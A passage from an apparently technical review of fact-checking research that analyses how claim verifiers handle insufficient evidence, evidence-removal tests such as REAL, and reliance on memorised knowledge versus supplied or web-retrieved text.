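| Near-miss | 72.5 | 65.2 | 67.6 | 67.5 | 56.1 | 69.1% |
| Cited | 76.8 | 76.8 | 59.9 | 50.8 | 57.8 | 67.9% |
| Mixture of the first three | 98.9 | 98.9 | 96.0 | 37.9 | 27.3 | 17.8% |
| Mixture of near-miss and cited | 75.4 | 72.9 | 69.4 | 66.2 | 65.2 | 77.0% |
| Mixture of all five | 90.3 | 90.3 | 90.1 | 80.2 | 80.3 | 91.5% |

DeBERTa, RoBERTa and SciBERT, each trained five times, all had perfect scores on placeholders but scored zero on related text.

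The placeholder-trained DeBERTa apparently learned to answer NEI when the text was short. The placeholders average two tokens (words or pieces of words). The average lengths reported for each version of the data imply about 22 tokens for position-biased texts and 180 to 225 for the other three families. The model nearly always answered NEI to the shorter texts and never to the near-miss and cited ones. It also correctly answered NEI to 89.8% of a separate set of insufficient texts, which came from the same document as the real evidence and average 24 tokens. RoBERTa was correct on only about half of that set and SciBERT on none of it, so the same training data produced different rules in different models.

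Training on random text had a similar weakness. A verifier trained only on off-topic NEI examples can classify them correctly by comparing topics, and the one trained on random text recognised just 21.6% of the audited examples. Comparing topics may also be enough to classify the randomly swapped pairs that Elazar and colleagues added to NLI training data.

The study's own figures suggest that the placeholder-trained model's errors were not high-confidence misclassification, as the study describes them. The model answered "supports" for 87% of the audited examples and gave that verdict an average probability of 54% across all of them. Its average confidence in those answers was therefore at most 0.54 / 0.87 = 62%. It gave NEI a probability of about 1% and came close to guessing between the other two verdicts.

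The DeBERTa models were weak verifiers overall. The placeholder-trained model had a macro-F1 of 68.4 when tested on the same kind of data it was trained on. Since its NEI score was 100, its average F1 on the other two verdicts was (3 × 68.4 − 100) / 2 = 52.6. The same calculation gives 29 for the model trained on cited text. That model was better at recognizing related but insufficient evidence, but it performed poorly on evidence that settled the claim.

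Mixed training helped considerably, as long as the mixture contained related text. The mixture of all five families did best on the near-miss and cited tests, but it probably also contained the most examples, because each mixture combined single-family datasets.

They controlled for this when fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Every version had 831 training examples, including 294 labeled "not enough information" (NEI), and only the evidence in the NEI examples differed between versions. The last column below comes from 114 claims, each tested with evidence that settles it and with evidence that doesn't.

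| NEI examples in training | Placeholder, NEI F1 | Near-miss and cited, NEI F1 | Audited, answered NEI | "Refutes" F1 | Both verdicts right for the same claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 84.7 | 79.3 | 96.3% | 53.2 | 53.5% |
| Placeholder | 100 | 5.4 | 1.1% | 64.5 | 12.6% |
| Near-miss and cited | 92.0 | 83.4 | 90.0% | 78.4 | 65.3% |
| All five | 95.5 | 81.7 | 85.6% | 79.5 | 65.4% |

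Without fine-tuning, Qwen already recognised most cases of insufficient evidence, partly because it overused NEI, giving that verdict for 45% of the test examples when it was correct for 34.5%. Fine-tuning on placeholders destroyed this ability. Fine-tuning on related text reduced the excess of NEI verdicts and made the model better at distinguishing all three verdicts. Adding the three easier families to the mixture, with the number of examples held constant, brought no clear gain. This experiment is better evidence than the statin example of what fine-tuning teaches, which depends on the NEI examples used.

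The researchers found the same fall from 100 to zero in smaller experiments on FEVER and on HoVer, a dataset of claims that need facts from several Wikipedia pages. One HoVer claim is that Brett Herron's team competes in two named rugby competitions. A placeholder-trained model still gave "supports" a probability of 98% with one of the necessary facts removed. No annotator checked the NEI examples in these two experiments, so the remaining text may have been enough to verify or refute some of the claims. The researchers recommend reporting every NEI score with a description of how its examples were made and the rates of false support and false refutation.

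### Training on evidence with parts removed

Four years earlier, Atanasova and colleagues had found a way to make NEI examples from evidence that settles a claim. Their program uses a grammatical parser to find parts of a text, such as a date, an adjective, a subordinate clause or a whole sentence, that can be removed while leaving the remaining sentences fluent. They applied it to FEVER, HoVer and VitaminC, keeping examples that BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT had all judged correctly with the complete evidence.

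They then sorted the shortened examples into three groups of 1,000: those where all three models now answered NEI, those where none did, and those where the models disagreed. Annotators decided whether the remaining text was still enough to judge the claim, and their agreement was high (Fleiss kappa of 0.81). The resulting test set is called SufficientFacts.

When all three models predicted NEI, the annotators agreed in 972 of 1,000 cases. When all three predicted that the evidence was sufficient, essential information was missing in 430 of 1,000. The researchers chose equal numbers from each group regardless of how common it was, so 43% isn't the models' overall error rate. The same caution applies to the detection rates of 63% for dates and 21% for adverbial modifiers. A missing adverb can be easy to overlook. If a claim says that someone "heavily revised" a screenplay, evidence without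 "heavily" still matches almost all the rest of the claim.

ALBERT was the best of the three models at detecting insufficient evidence and the worst at identifying evidence that was still sufficient, while BERT showed the opposite pattern. Some of the difference between them therefore comes from how readily each predicts NEI.

For training, Atanasova and colleagues made new examples from every supported or refuted one:

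1. Remove part of the evidence, and keep the result as an insufficient text if the other two models answer NEI. When BERT is being trained, for instance, RoBERTa and ALBERT decide.
2. Find the sentence in the same document that shares the most words with the claim but isn't part of the evidence. Add it to the full evidence, which remains sufficient.
3. Use that extra sentence alone as another insufficient text.

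They used these texts in two ways. Counterfactual augmentation adds them to the training data as ordinary examples, labelled NEI if the text is insufficient and with the original verdict otherwise. The alternative keeps the original examples and adds a contrastive loss to the usual one:

loss_C = −log σ(s(h, h⁺)) − Σ_k log σ(1 − s(h, h⁻_k))

h is the network's vector for the claim with its original evidence, h⁺ is the vector with the extra sentence added, and each h⁻_k is a vector for an insufficient text. The function s is cosine similarity minus a constant, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The published formula lacks the minus signs needed if training is to minimise the loss. The loss falls as h moves towards h⁺ and away from each h⁻_k. Unlike the loss of Khosla and colleagues, it doesn't use the verdicts, so the model learns that incomplete evidence is different but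 doesn't learn to answer NEI.

The table gives macro-F1 on SufficientFacts, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset | Model | Ordinary training | With contrastive loss | With augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | BERT | 59.5 | 65.8 | 67.2 |
| | RoBERTa | 59.1 | 68.0 | 69.6 |
| | ALBERT | 63.0 | 70.8 | 68.6 |
| HoVer | BERT | 58.2 | 74.9 | 75.0 |
| | RoBERTa | 64.8 | 75.4 | 77.1 |
| | ALBERT | 66.3 | 72.8 | 76.1 |
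| VitaminC | BERT | 58.5 | 62.3 | 72.9 |
| | RoBERTa | 69.1 | 72.2 | 75.8 |
| | ALBERT | 66.6 | 68.1 | 75.1 |

Augmentation with labelled examples was better than the contrastive loss in eight of the nine comparisons, with an average gain of 10.3 points against 7.3. The difference was greatest on VitaminC, where augmentation added 9.9 points on average and the contrastive loss added 2.8.

The abstract reports gains of up to 17.8 points on this test, but the largest difference in the published results is 16.8, for BERT on HoVer. HoVer also merges "refutes" and NEI into one label, so a gain on HoVer doesn't show that a model can tell the two apart. On the ordinary test sets, augmentation raised F1 by up to 2.6 points and by 0.9 on average.

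The same program made the training and test examples, so part of the improvement may come from learning to recognize that program's cuts. Step 1 also keeps only omissions that two models already detect, which leaves out many of the hardest cases. In a separate test, Atanasova and colleagues paired each claim with the evidence for another claim with similar wording. Augmentation raised the share of NEI verdicts from 81.9% to 94.7% for RoBERTa on FEVER, but lowered it from 80.7% to 75.7% for ALBERT on VitaminC. REAL, a later training method, also removes evidence, mainly to stop models from answering from memory.

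Other uses of contrastive loss in fact-checking address relevance rather than sufficiency. *MultiCheck* and *Checking Fact with Better Retrieval* (2026) both use it to match claims with related text, the latter to retrieve evidence.

### From noticing evidence to reading it

A verifier can respond to the presence of evidence without using its content, and a test that deletes all the text won't reveal this. In one such test, Atanasova and colleagues gave their models the SufficientFacts claims with no evidence. BERT trained on HoVer still gave a verdict other than NEI on 36% of them, which the researchers take as a sign that it had learned cues in the claims. Models trained on FEVER or VitaminC gave such verdicts on fewer than 4%, but these low rates don't rule out that they followed the claim's wording whenever text was present.

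A better test gives the verifier two texts with similar length, topic and wording, only one of which settles the claim. The 114 claims in the Qwen experiment partly meet this standard, since the claim stays the same and both texts have content, but the researchers did not match the texts for length or style. A verifier that answers NEI to everything would also pass half of that test. SciBERT trained on position-biased examples did almost this. It labelled all the insufficient texts NEI, but was right on only 0.6% of the same claims when the evidence settled them.

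Partial evidence misleads language models in question answering too. *CLADE* (2026) compares pages that contain nothing about the answer with pages that give only its broad category. Qwen2.5-7B declined to answer 83.8% of the time with an uninformative page and 55.3% with a partly informative one. Part of this gap arose because models guessed more often on the second group of questions even without a page. After correcting for this, uninformative pages raised the rate of declining by an average of 28.5 points across three models, and partly informative pages raised it by 14.7. The additional answers were wrong slightly more often than right.

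Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, fine-tuned language models so that their stated confidence matched how often they answered correctly with a given set of evidence. After this training, the models' confidence on medical diagnosis and questions that require several facts came to depend on which evidence was present as well as on how much. The study did not test claim verification.

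VitaminC's real revisions already provide closely matched texts for this purpose. But after ordinary training, VitaminC-trained models scored 58.5 to 69.1 on the VitaminC part of SufficientFacts, while FEVER-trained models scored 59.1 to 63.0 on the FEVER part, and BERT did slightly worse with VitaminC. The comparison if anything favours VitaminC, because the FEVER part also includes removals of whole sentences, which were harder for the models to detect. Training on VitaminC's pairs taught verifiers to respond when a fact changes, but gave them at most a modest advantage in noticing that a fact is missing.

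## Verdicts drawn from memorised knowledge

A verifier can also return the right verdict because it learned the relevant fact in pretraining. For example, a language model trained on Wikipedia can confirm that Queen is a British rock band formed in London, whatever evidence it is given.

A verdict drawn from memorised knowledge looks the same in a model's output as one that follows a cue in the claim, because neither depends on the evidence. But a cue such as "did not" points to the same label whatever the claim is about, and a model learns it from the labels of one dataset. Memorised knowledge varies by subject and can be learned without labelled claims. For example, a model may have memorised where Queen formed but not where an obscure band did.

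Cues in a claim's wording stop working when the claims come from other writers, while a memorised fact still applies after rewording but can go out of date. A model trained before Simona Halep won Wimbledon would, if it answered from memory, still support the claim that she had never won it.

### Removing the evidence that a verifier cites

Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) test for this problem by removing evidence in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*. The verifier receives a claim and a numbered list of sentences, and returns a verdict and the numbers of the sentences that justify it. The researchers delete those sentences and ask again with the shorter list, repeating this for four rounds. An ideal verifier would switch to "not enough information" (NEI) as soon as nothing left on the list settled the claim. With the claim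 about Queen, a Llama model first cited sentence 1. After the researchers deleted that sentence, the model still answered "supports" and cited sentence 7, which did not support the claim.

Let a_r be the accuracy after r rounds of removal, always scored against the original label. High accuracy after a removal is therefore a bad sign. Dividing by the starting accuracy gives g_r = a_r / a_0, and the three metrics are

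immediate sensitivity: IS = 1 − g_1

end-state retention: ER = 1 − g_4

ideal offset: IO = 1 − (a_1 + a_2 + a_3 + a_4) / 4

A perfect verifier would score close to 100% on all three metrics. The name of the second metric, ER, is misleading, because a high score means the verifier retained few of its verdicts.

Suppose a verifier starts at 90% accuracy and then scores 54%, 36%, 27% and 27%. Its IS is 1 − 54/90 = 40%, its ER is 1 − 27/90 = 70%, and its IO is 1 − 0.36 = 64%. IO isn't divided by the starting accuracy, so verifiers that were often wrong to begin with tend to score better on it. If every accuracy were half as high, IS and ER would stay the same but IO would rise to 82%.

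The table gives the results on FEVER. The accuracies after removal are derived from the published metrics, for example, a_1 = a_0 × (1 − IS). The last two rows show versions of Llama-3.1-8B that Deng and colleagues fine-tuned, one in the ordinary way and one with their method, REAL.

| Verifier | Accuracy with all evidence | After first removal | After fourth removal | IS | ER | IO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
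| GPT-4o-mini | 87.2% | 39% | 19% | 54.9 | 78.2 | 71.3 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 80.8% | 20% | 1% | 75.2 | 98.3 | 90.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 83.2% | 27% | 4% | 67.0 | 95.5 | 85.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.1% | 47% | 27% | 43.8 | 67.9 | 62.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 96.2% | 86% | 86% | 10.8 | 11.0 | 14.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, REAL | 95.7% | 1% | 0% | 99.1 | 100 | 99.7 |

Deng and colleagues conclude that off-the-shelf models rely more on memorised knowledge than on the evidence. The figures for Gemini and Qwen don't fit that conclusion, because nearly all their verdicts had disappeared by the fourth round. Only the list of sentences changes between rounds, while the model's memory and the wording of the claim stay the same, so the verdicts that disappeared in later rounds probably rested on evidence that had still been on the list. FEVER's annotators marked enough sentences to settle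 each claim but not every sentence that could settle it, and untuned Llama cited only 69% of the ones they marked. The accuracy left after four rounds, 27% for Llama and 19% for GPT-4o-mini, is a better guide to the combined effect of memory and cues.

Verifiers rarely switched to the opposite verdict, although such switches could also explain a fall in accuracy. Direct changes between "supports" and "refutes" averaged 3% or less for every model on every dataset.

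The test also assumes that a model cites the sentences it used. *Cited but Unused* (2026) examines cases in question answering where that assumption fails. The researchers replaced the correct value in every retrieved passage, so any answer that gave the original value had to come from memory. In 35 cases, Qwen2.5-7B gave such an answer and cited a passage that didn't contain the value. An NLI model that compared each answer with its cited passage did little better than chance at identifying these cases (0.53, where 0.5 is chance). On average, it rated the answers from memory as better supported than the others.

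### Was the fine-tuned model ever taught to answer NEI?

Ordinary fine-tuning raised Llama's accuracy by 13 points, but immediate sensitivity fell from 43.8 to 10.8. Deng and colleagues suggest that a verifier trained this way may learn to preserve its verdicts by relying on memorised knowledge.

A simpler explanation is that ordinary fine-tuning trained the model not to answer NEI. The researchers excluded NEI claims from all their datasets because such claims come with no documents and would have required a separate search. For ordinary fine-tuning, they used only claims with gold evidence, all of which are supported or refuted, so NEI was never the right answer. Any probability the model gave to NEI increased its loss, so training pushed that probability towards zero. A model that no longer answers NEI will keep choosing between the other two verdicts after the evidence is removed, whether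 or not it remembers anything about the subject.

The fine-tuned model's results fit this account. Its accuracy was 85.8% after the first removal and 85.6% after the fourth, while the untuned model's fell from 47% to 27%. Deng and colleagues don't report how often the fine-tuned model answered NEI, which would show whether the account is correct.

The lack of NEI training explains why the model kept giving verdicts, but not why so many were right. Guessing between two equally common labels would score 50%. Some of the accuracy above that must come from the claims' wording, since the BART model that Park and colleagues trained on FEVER claims alone reached 79% with two labels. Sentences that the model had failed to cite may also have helped. Guessing, wording and uncited sentences together leave little of the accuracy that only memory could explain.

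Climate-FEVER, a dataset of real-world claims about the climate, is a better test of memorised knowledge than FEVER because FEVER's annotators didn't write its claims. The ordinary fine-tuned model scored 84.5% on it with all the evidence and 77.6% after four removals. Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, had the untuned Llama-3.1-8B label the dataset's 907 supported and refuted claims as one or the other, with no evidence. It scored 72%, but their figures for each label imply that always choosing the more common label would score about the same.

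Llama did more than repeat the more common label, however. It correctly classified 86% of the claims with one label and 67% of those with the other. That averages 77%, compared with 50% for a model that always gives the same answer. So it had learned something about the climate, or at least could distinguish plausible claims from implausible ones. Having to choose between two verdicts explains most of the performance the fine-tuned model retained, without any change in how much it relied on memory.

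Despite its low sensitivity score, the fine-tuned model used evidence for at least some verdicts on FEVER, where it lost about ten points when the cited sentences were removed. To find out whether fine-tuning itself strengthens reliance on memory, a researcher would need to repeat the experiment with NEI examples in the training data. In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, Qwen2.5-7B recognised 90% of the audited NEI examples after ordinary fine-tuning that included related but inconclusive texts.

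### Training with and without the evidence

REAL, short for Rigorous Evidence Ablation Learning, supplies the missing verdict. For each supported or refuted claim, the model sees the full list of sentences S and must return the right verdict l* and the gold evidence E*. It also sees S_abl, the same list without the gold evidence, and must return NEI and cite nothing:

loss = −log P(l*, E* | c, S) − log P(NEI, ∅ | c, S_abl)

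Suppose a model gives the correct output a probability of 0.9 with the evidence, but gives NEI a probability of only 0.05 without it. Ordinary fine-tuning counts only the first prediction, for a loss of 0.11. REAL adds a loss of 3.00 for the second, so nearly all of the total loss comes from the model's behaviour without evidence.

If the shortened list still contains a sentence that settles the claim, the second part trains the model to give the wrong answer. Deng and colleagues therefore asked GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and Qwen-2.5-32B to find evidence sentences independently, and added those that a majority chose. They call this step evidence enhancement.

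They trained only on FEVER, then tested on FEVER and three other datasets. Check-COVID pairs claims about COVID-19 with evidence from scientific and medical sources.

| Dataset | Accuracy: untuned | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: REAL | IS: untuned | IS: ordinary | IS: REAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 83.1% | 96.2% | 95.7% | 43.8 | 10.8 | 99.1 |
| SciFact | 82.7% | 90.0% | 89.4% | 47.7 | 9.8 | 92.2 |
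| Climate-FEVER | 69.4% | 84.5% | 74.9% | 37.1 | 3.9 | 95.6 |
| Check-COVID | 83.1% | 87.9% | 88.9% | 44.7 | 9.2 | 92.6 |

The tendency to answer NEI when evidence is missing clearly carried over to new subjects. It also appeared when the researchers applied REAL to Qwen-2.5-7B, whose sensitivity on FEVER rose from 60.0 to 99.0.

Deng and colleagues write that this improvement does not reduce accuracy, which is true compared with the untuned models. A fairer comparison is with a model that had the enhanced evidence but not the examples with evidence removed. REAL scored lower than that model by 0.4 points on FEVER, 1.7 on SciFact, 2.2 on Check-COVID and 9.9 on Climate-FEVER. Its 74.9% on Climate-FEVER is less than three points above the score from always giving the more common label.

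REAL probably answers NEI to many Climate-FEVER claims even with the full evidence, although the study doesn't break down the errors. Climate-FEVER's evidence consists of isolated sentences from several sources, which may resemble the incomplete lists that REAL learned to reject. Some of these NEI answers could be justified, because the sentences may not fully settle the claim. If the ordinary model filled such gaps with memorised knowledge, its higher score reflects that knowledge rather than better use of the evidence.

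Evidence enhancement seems mainly to have taught the models to cite more sentences, though its designers credit it with preventing false NEI examples. On Climate-FEVER, leaving it out lowered the F1 score for choosing evidence sentences from 66.7 to 41.3. Leaving it out of ordinary fine-tuning lowered the score almost as much, from 66.7 to 44.7, even though ordinary fine-tuning uses no shortened lists. Verdicts on Climate-FEVER were slightly more accurate without it, at 77.4%.

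REAL's paired inputs contrast "supports" with NEI, or "refutes" with NEI, but never "supports" with "refutes", so each claim has only one verdict whenever evidence is present. A model could therefore learn to check whether the list contains a sentence that addresses the claim and, if it does, take the verdict from memory. Such a model would score almost perfectly on all three metrics in REAL's own test. Detecting this would require evidence with a changed fact, as in the VitaminC pairs, and Deng and colleagues didn't test REAL on any.

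### Looking for memory inside the model

Deng and colleagues looked for more direct signs of memory in the models' internal activity. They ran a verifier with two prompts, one with instructions to judge the claim strictly by the evidence and the other with no evidence and instructions to use general knowledge. For each prompt, they identified the neurons that accounted for 90% of the activation. The two sets overlapped by 73.3%. The researchers interpret the neurons specific to the knowledge prompt as a trace of memorised facts, but the prompts also differ in length and instructions, and those differences alone could activate different neurons.

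Their second analysis follows the model through the rounds of removal. Let h^(r) be the vector in the model's final layer just before it starts its answer in round r, and h^(K) the corresponding vector for the knowledge prompt. They measure

Dir = cos( h^(r) − h^(0), h^(K) − h^(0) )

The value is 1 if removing evidence moves the model's state directly towards its state when answering from memorised knowledge, and 0 if the movement is unrelated to that direction. On FEVER, SciFact and Check-COVID, the value rose over the rounds in the untuned Llama but stayed nearly flat with REAL. On Climate-FEVER, the two models' confidence intervals overlapped.

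On SciFact, the untuned model's rise was small, from 0.427 to 0.456, while REAL stayed at about 0.430. Part of the rise would be expected even if the model didn't use memory, because each removal shortens the evidence prompt and makes it more like a prompt with no evidence. REAL has usually settled on NEI after the first removal, so little is left to change in later rounds. Because the comparison is between REAL and the untuned model, it doesn't show why the ordinary fine-tuned model kept its verdicts.

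### How training can shift reliance from text to memory

Better evidence that fine-tuning can strengthen reliance on memory comes from outside claim verification. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) studied instruction tuning, the stage at which developers train a language model on requests paired with good responses. They tested models at many points during this training on passages that contradicted well-known facts, such as one implying that the capital of France is Lyon. They measured context reliance, the share of questions that a model answers according to the passage.

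Training a model to follow instructions can first increase and then reduce its reliance on the text it is given. When Llama2-7B was trained on a dataset called TULU, its reliance on passages about fictional world events rose from 40% to almost 90%, then declined, even as its scores on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and reading continued to improve. The decline is unexpected because many of the training requests come with a text to work from. The same rise and fall appeared with two other training datasets and with two other model families, Pythia and Mistral. Telling the models in the prompt to prioritise the passage didn't prevent the decline.

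Goyal and colleagues ruled out two obvious explanations for why models came to rely less on the passage during training. One was that the models had memorised training facts that clashed with the test passages. But reliance still fell when the researchers removed every example that named a country or its capital, about 5% of the Alpaca dataset, and tested the model on capitals. The other was that too few training examples came with a text. Reliance also fell when they kept only the examples that had one, about 30% of Alpaca. It fell even when they trained on SQuAD, where every answer appears word for word in the passage.

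Goyal and colleagues' explanation depends on whether the model needs the text to answer. They call an example context-critical if the model can't answer without the text, as when it is asked for the top five players according to a table of scores. An example is non-context-critical if the model could answer from memory, as when it is asked which country Lionel Messi plays for and given an overview of his career. To test the explanation, they removed the quarter of the examples whose answers the model could predict best without the text. The model's reliance on the text then barely fell, in both Alpaca and SQuAD.

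They also derived the rise and fall mathematically for a very small network with one layer of attention. Its input is a context c, a subject s and a relation r, such as "Bangkok, Thailand, capital". The score it gives to a possible answer a is

score(a) = σ_c · v_c(a) + σ_s · v_s(a) + σ_r · v_r(a)

Each σ is how much attention the network gives to the corresponding part of the input, and each v is how strongly that part supports a given answer. Training adjusts the attention. For Thailand, v_s favours Bangkok because the network learned that fact in pretraining. For a subject it learned nothing about, v_s is the same for every answer, and only the context helps identify the right one.

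An example's influence on attention is roughly proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the right answer. Suppose p starts at 0.1 for examples that need the context and 0.7 for examples the network can solve from memory. Their influences are then 0.9 and 0.3, so attention moves towards the context. Later, p might be 0.97 and 0.85. The examples solvable from memory now have more influence, 0.15 compared with 0.03, so attention moves back towards the subject.

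Goyal and colleagues didn't test verifiers, but this account implies that long training on FEVER alone should weaken a verifier's reliance on evidence in a way that training on contrastive pairs would not. FEVER's evidence comes from Wikipedia, which is also in the pretraining text of most language models, so much of it repeats what a model has already memorised. In a contrastive pair, memorised knowledge can match at most one of the two texts, so the model needs the evidence to get the other verdict right. The flip rates in the VitaminC study fit this prediction, but Schuster and colleagues measured them only at the end of training, so they can't show whether reliance on evidence rose and then fell.

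Goyal and colleagues found that adding question-answering examples with altered facts made models rely more on the context, but only for similar questions. It didn't help with other conflicts between context and memorised knowledge, such as an instruction to end a famous quotation with the wrong word.

Other researchers emphasise how many training examples come with a text. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) finds that requests that depend on a supplied text are rare in three instruction datasets, and suggests that models learn to give the user's text less weight. Lee, Yoon and colleagues found in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* that models trained with supplied texts rely more on them and less on memory. The experiment with the text-only part of Alpaca suggests that the number of such examples can't be the whole explanation, since reliance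 on the supplied text fell there too.

The decline also depends on how the conflicting fact is presented. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) compares models before and after instruction tuning in three families. When the text was a short statement containing a substituted fact, the tuned models followed it much less often than the untuned ones. When a coherent passage supported the false fact, both tuned and untuned models followed it 88% to 100% of the time. Rejecting a bare assertion that contradicts the model's memorised knowledge may be sensible in a chatbot, but it is a fault in a verifier, whose evidence is often a single short sentence.

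A more radical approach keeps facts out of the model from the start. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes models pretrained on anonymised text. A version with 1.7 billion parameters answered 3.9% of questions on a factual recall test, compared with 34.7% for the same model trained on ordinary text. The confidence of the models trained on anonymised text matched their accuracy more closely when they had a passage to answer from.

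### How much models can verify without evidence

Memory can explain a verdict only if the model knows the answer. Bernardelle and colleagues measured how often five open models knew the answer on three datasets, first with the claim alone and then with the gold evidence. FEVEROUS is a successor to FEVER that also uses tables.

| Model | HoVer: claim only → with evidence | FEVEROUS | Climate-FEVER |
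|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55% → 61% | 62% → 76% | 72% → 80% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% → 63% | 62% → 82% | 75% → 79% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61% → 63% | 61% → 81% | 79% → 83% |
| Qwen3-32B | 64% → 65% | 64% → 82% | 82% → 85% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 58% → 63% | 62% → 82% | 83% → 84% |

On Climate-FEVER, the evidence raised the 70-billion-parameter Llama's accuracy by one point, so we can tell almost nothing from its 84% accuracy about whether it used the evidence. On FEVEROUS, the same model gained 20 points, so it must have used the evidence there. A small gain can also mean that the model had trouble with the evidence. That is the more likely reason on HoVer, where claims need facts from several pages and accuracy was low with or without the evidence.

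Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval*, try to exploit this ability. They compared 18 methods of judging claims without evidence on nine datasets. Their measure is the chance that a method rates a random false claim as more doubtful than a random true one, so guessing scores 50%. GPT-4.1 averaged 84.0%. Llama-3.1-8B scored 74.7% when asked directly, and 77.7% when the researchers trained a small classifier, INTRA, to read its internal states. Llama also scored 77.7% when given the top five search results for each claim, but across three models, search scored about four points higher than INTRA.

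If these scores came from memory, they should be higher for famous subjects. The results are mixed. A method that uses only the probability the model assigns to the sentence improved with the subject's popularity and failed on the rarest subjects. But asking the model directly worked best, relative to the other methods, on the rarest subjects. Vazhentsev and colleagues had Llama write the claims in that dataset, so a model might detect signs that a claim was made up even when it has no memorised knowledge of the person.

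### Claims dated after a model's training

Claims about events after a model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training text ends, should help isolate the effect of memory, because the model cannot have memorised those events. *RealFactBench* (2025) reports GPT-4o's accuracy as 70.1% on material from before 2024 and 48.7% on later material. But claims from different years may also differ in difficulty.

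*VeriTaS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,500 claims, 100 from each quarter between early 2020 and early 2026, many of them with images or videos. About half are claims that professional fact-checkers had examined, and the rest are corrected versions that language models wrote from the fact-checkers' articles. Models rate each claim from −1 (false or misleading) to +1 (accurate) and are scored by mean squared error, which would be at most 1 for a model that always answered 0. Without web search, the average error rose from about 0.6 for claims before each model's cutoff to more than 0.8 for claims after it. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it rose from about 0.3 to over 0.7. Error also rose for claims without images or videos, so the growing share of video doesn't explain the increase.

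Yet models did fairly well on some claims they could not have seen. Another test used 1,000 claims, half of them accurate, from the first quarter of 2026, after every model's cutoff. Gemini 3 Flash put 81.4% of the claims in the correct one of three categories without search and 90.5% with it. Claude Opus 4.6 gained more from search, going from 62.2% to 89.6%.

Language models can probably check some new claims from what they already know. In *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?*, He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected 901 claims that fact-checkers examined in the last quarter of 2025. They had six language models write a fact-checking article about each claim from memory, then compared the facts in it with those in the professional article. By all three of their similarity measures, the models could probably check between 17.1% (GPT-5.2) and 29.3% (Qwen3.5) of the claims this way.

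Some of these claims had recent dates but described older events. One concerned an English town that had cancelled its New Year's Eve fireworks for the sake of a walrus, which happened in 2022. Others needed a short inference. For the claim that Barron Trump had announced a run for the US Senate in 2028, the models' answers cited the facts that he was born in 2006 and that senators must be at least 30. These facts make the claim unlikely but don't strictly refute it, since a person can announce a candidacy without being eligible. A verifier given only those two facts as evidence should answer NEI.

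When the models could search the web, all six were 5 to 11 points more accurate on the claims they could probably check from memory than on the others. Both groups of claims came from the same months and sources, so this comparison is cleaner than one between earlier and later claims. The similarity measures are rough, however. The two that compare meaning matched human judgments on 76% and 82% of a sample.

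It is harder to establish what a model relies on when it has no memory of the event. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) asked a model to name its basis for judging AI-written false claims about events after its cutoff. In a sample of 240, the model cited general knowledge 122 times (for example, that the World Economic Forum does not implant microchips in people), no reliable basis 108 times, resemblance to a familiar conspiracy theory 9 times and recall of specific facts once. These self-reports may not reflect how the model reached its verdicts, but they suggest that a model can judge a recent claim correctly without a memorised fact or a telltale phrase.

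Open questions leave less room for relying on memorised knowledge than verdicts do, because a model has to produce the answer rather than choose between two or three labels. In *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna without search correctly answered 24 of 103 questions about facts that had changed after its cutoff.

A model's knowledge cutoff may matter much less when it has evidence. *CAAFC* (2026) tested a fact-checking system built on Llama-3.3-70B on 196 claims published after the model's release. The system judged 90.8% of them correctly using retrieved evidence, nearly the same as for older claims.

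## Evidence retrieved from the web

In most experiments on whether verifiers use evidence, the evidence was a sentence or two that an annotator had chosen or rewritten. A working system has to judge claims from whatever a search engine returns, which may be long, inconclusive or contradictory.

*A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* introduced the DRUID dataset to study how models handle such text. The researchers took 1,329 claims from seven sources, mostly fact-checking sites, and collected up to five pieces of evidence for each. For most claims, one piece was the summary of the fact-checkers' own article. The rest came from web pages that Google and Bing returned, cut down to the passages that a ranking model rated closest to the claim. Two annotators labelled each of the 5,490 samples:

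| Evidence | Samples | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the claim | 909 | 17% |
| Refutes the claim | 1,760 | 32% |
| Insufficient | 2,730 | 50% |
| Irrelevant | 91 | 2% |

Among the samples with insufficient evidence, the evidence leaned towards the claim in 685 and against it in 557, contradicted itself in 410 and was neutral in 1,078. For about a third of the claims, one piece of evidence supported the claim and another refuted it.

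### How far models follow real evidence

The study scores how much a model uses its evidence by asking for a verdict twice, first with the claim alone and then with the evidence added. Let p₀ and p₁ be the probabilities of an answer before and after. The change is scaled by the room there was for it:

Δ = (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀) if the probability rose

Δ = (p₁ − p₀) / p₀ if it fell

The context-use score (ACU) averages Δ over the answers "true", "false" and "none", after reversing the sign for answers that the evidence should make less likely. It ranges from −1 to 1, and a negative score means the model moved away from the evidence.

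One claim places the headquarters of the Danish Outdoor Council in Perth, but the evidence places them in Copenhagen. The evidence raised the probability Llama 3.1 8B assigned to "false" from 0.69 to 0.84 (Δ = 0.48). It lowered the probability of "none" from 0.17 to 0.15 (Δ = −0.12) and of "true" from 0.14 to 0.01 (Δ = −0.93). The score is (0.48 + 0.12 + 0.93) / 3 = 0.51.

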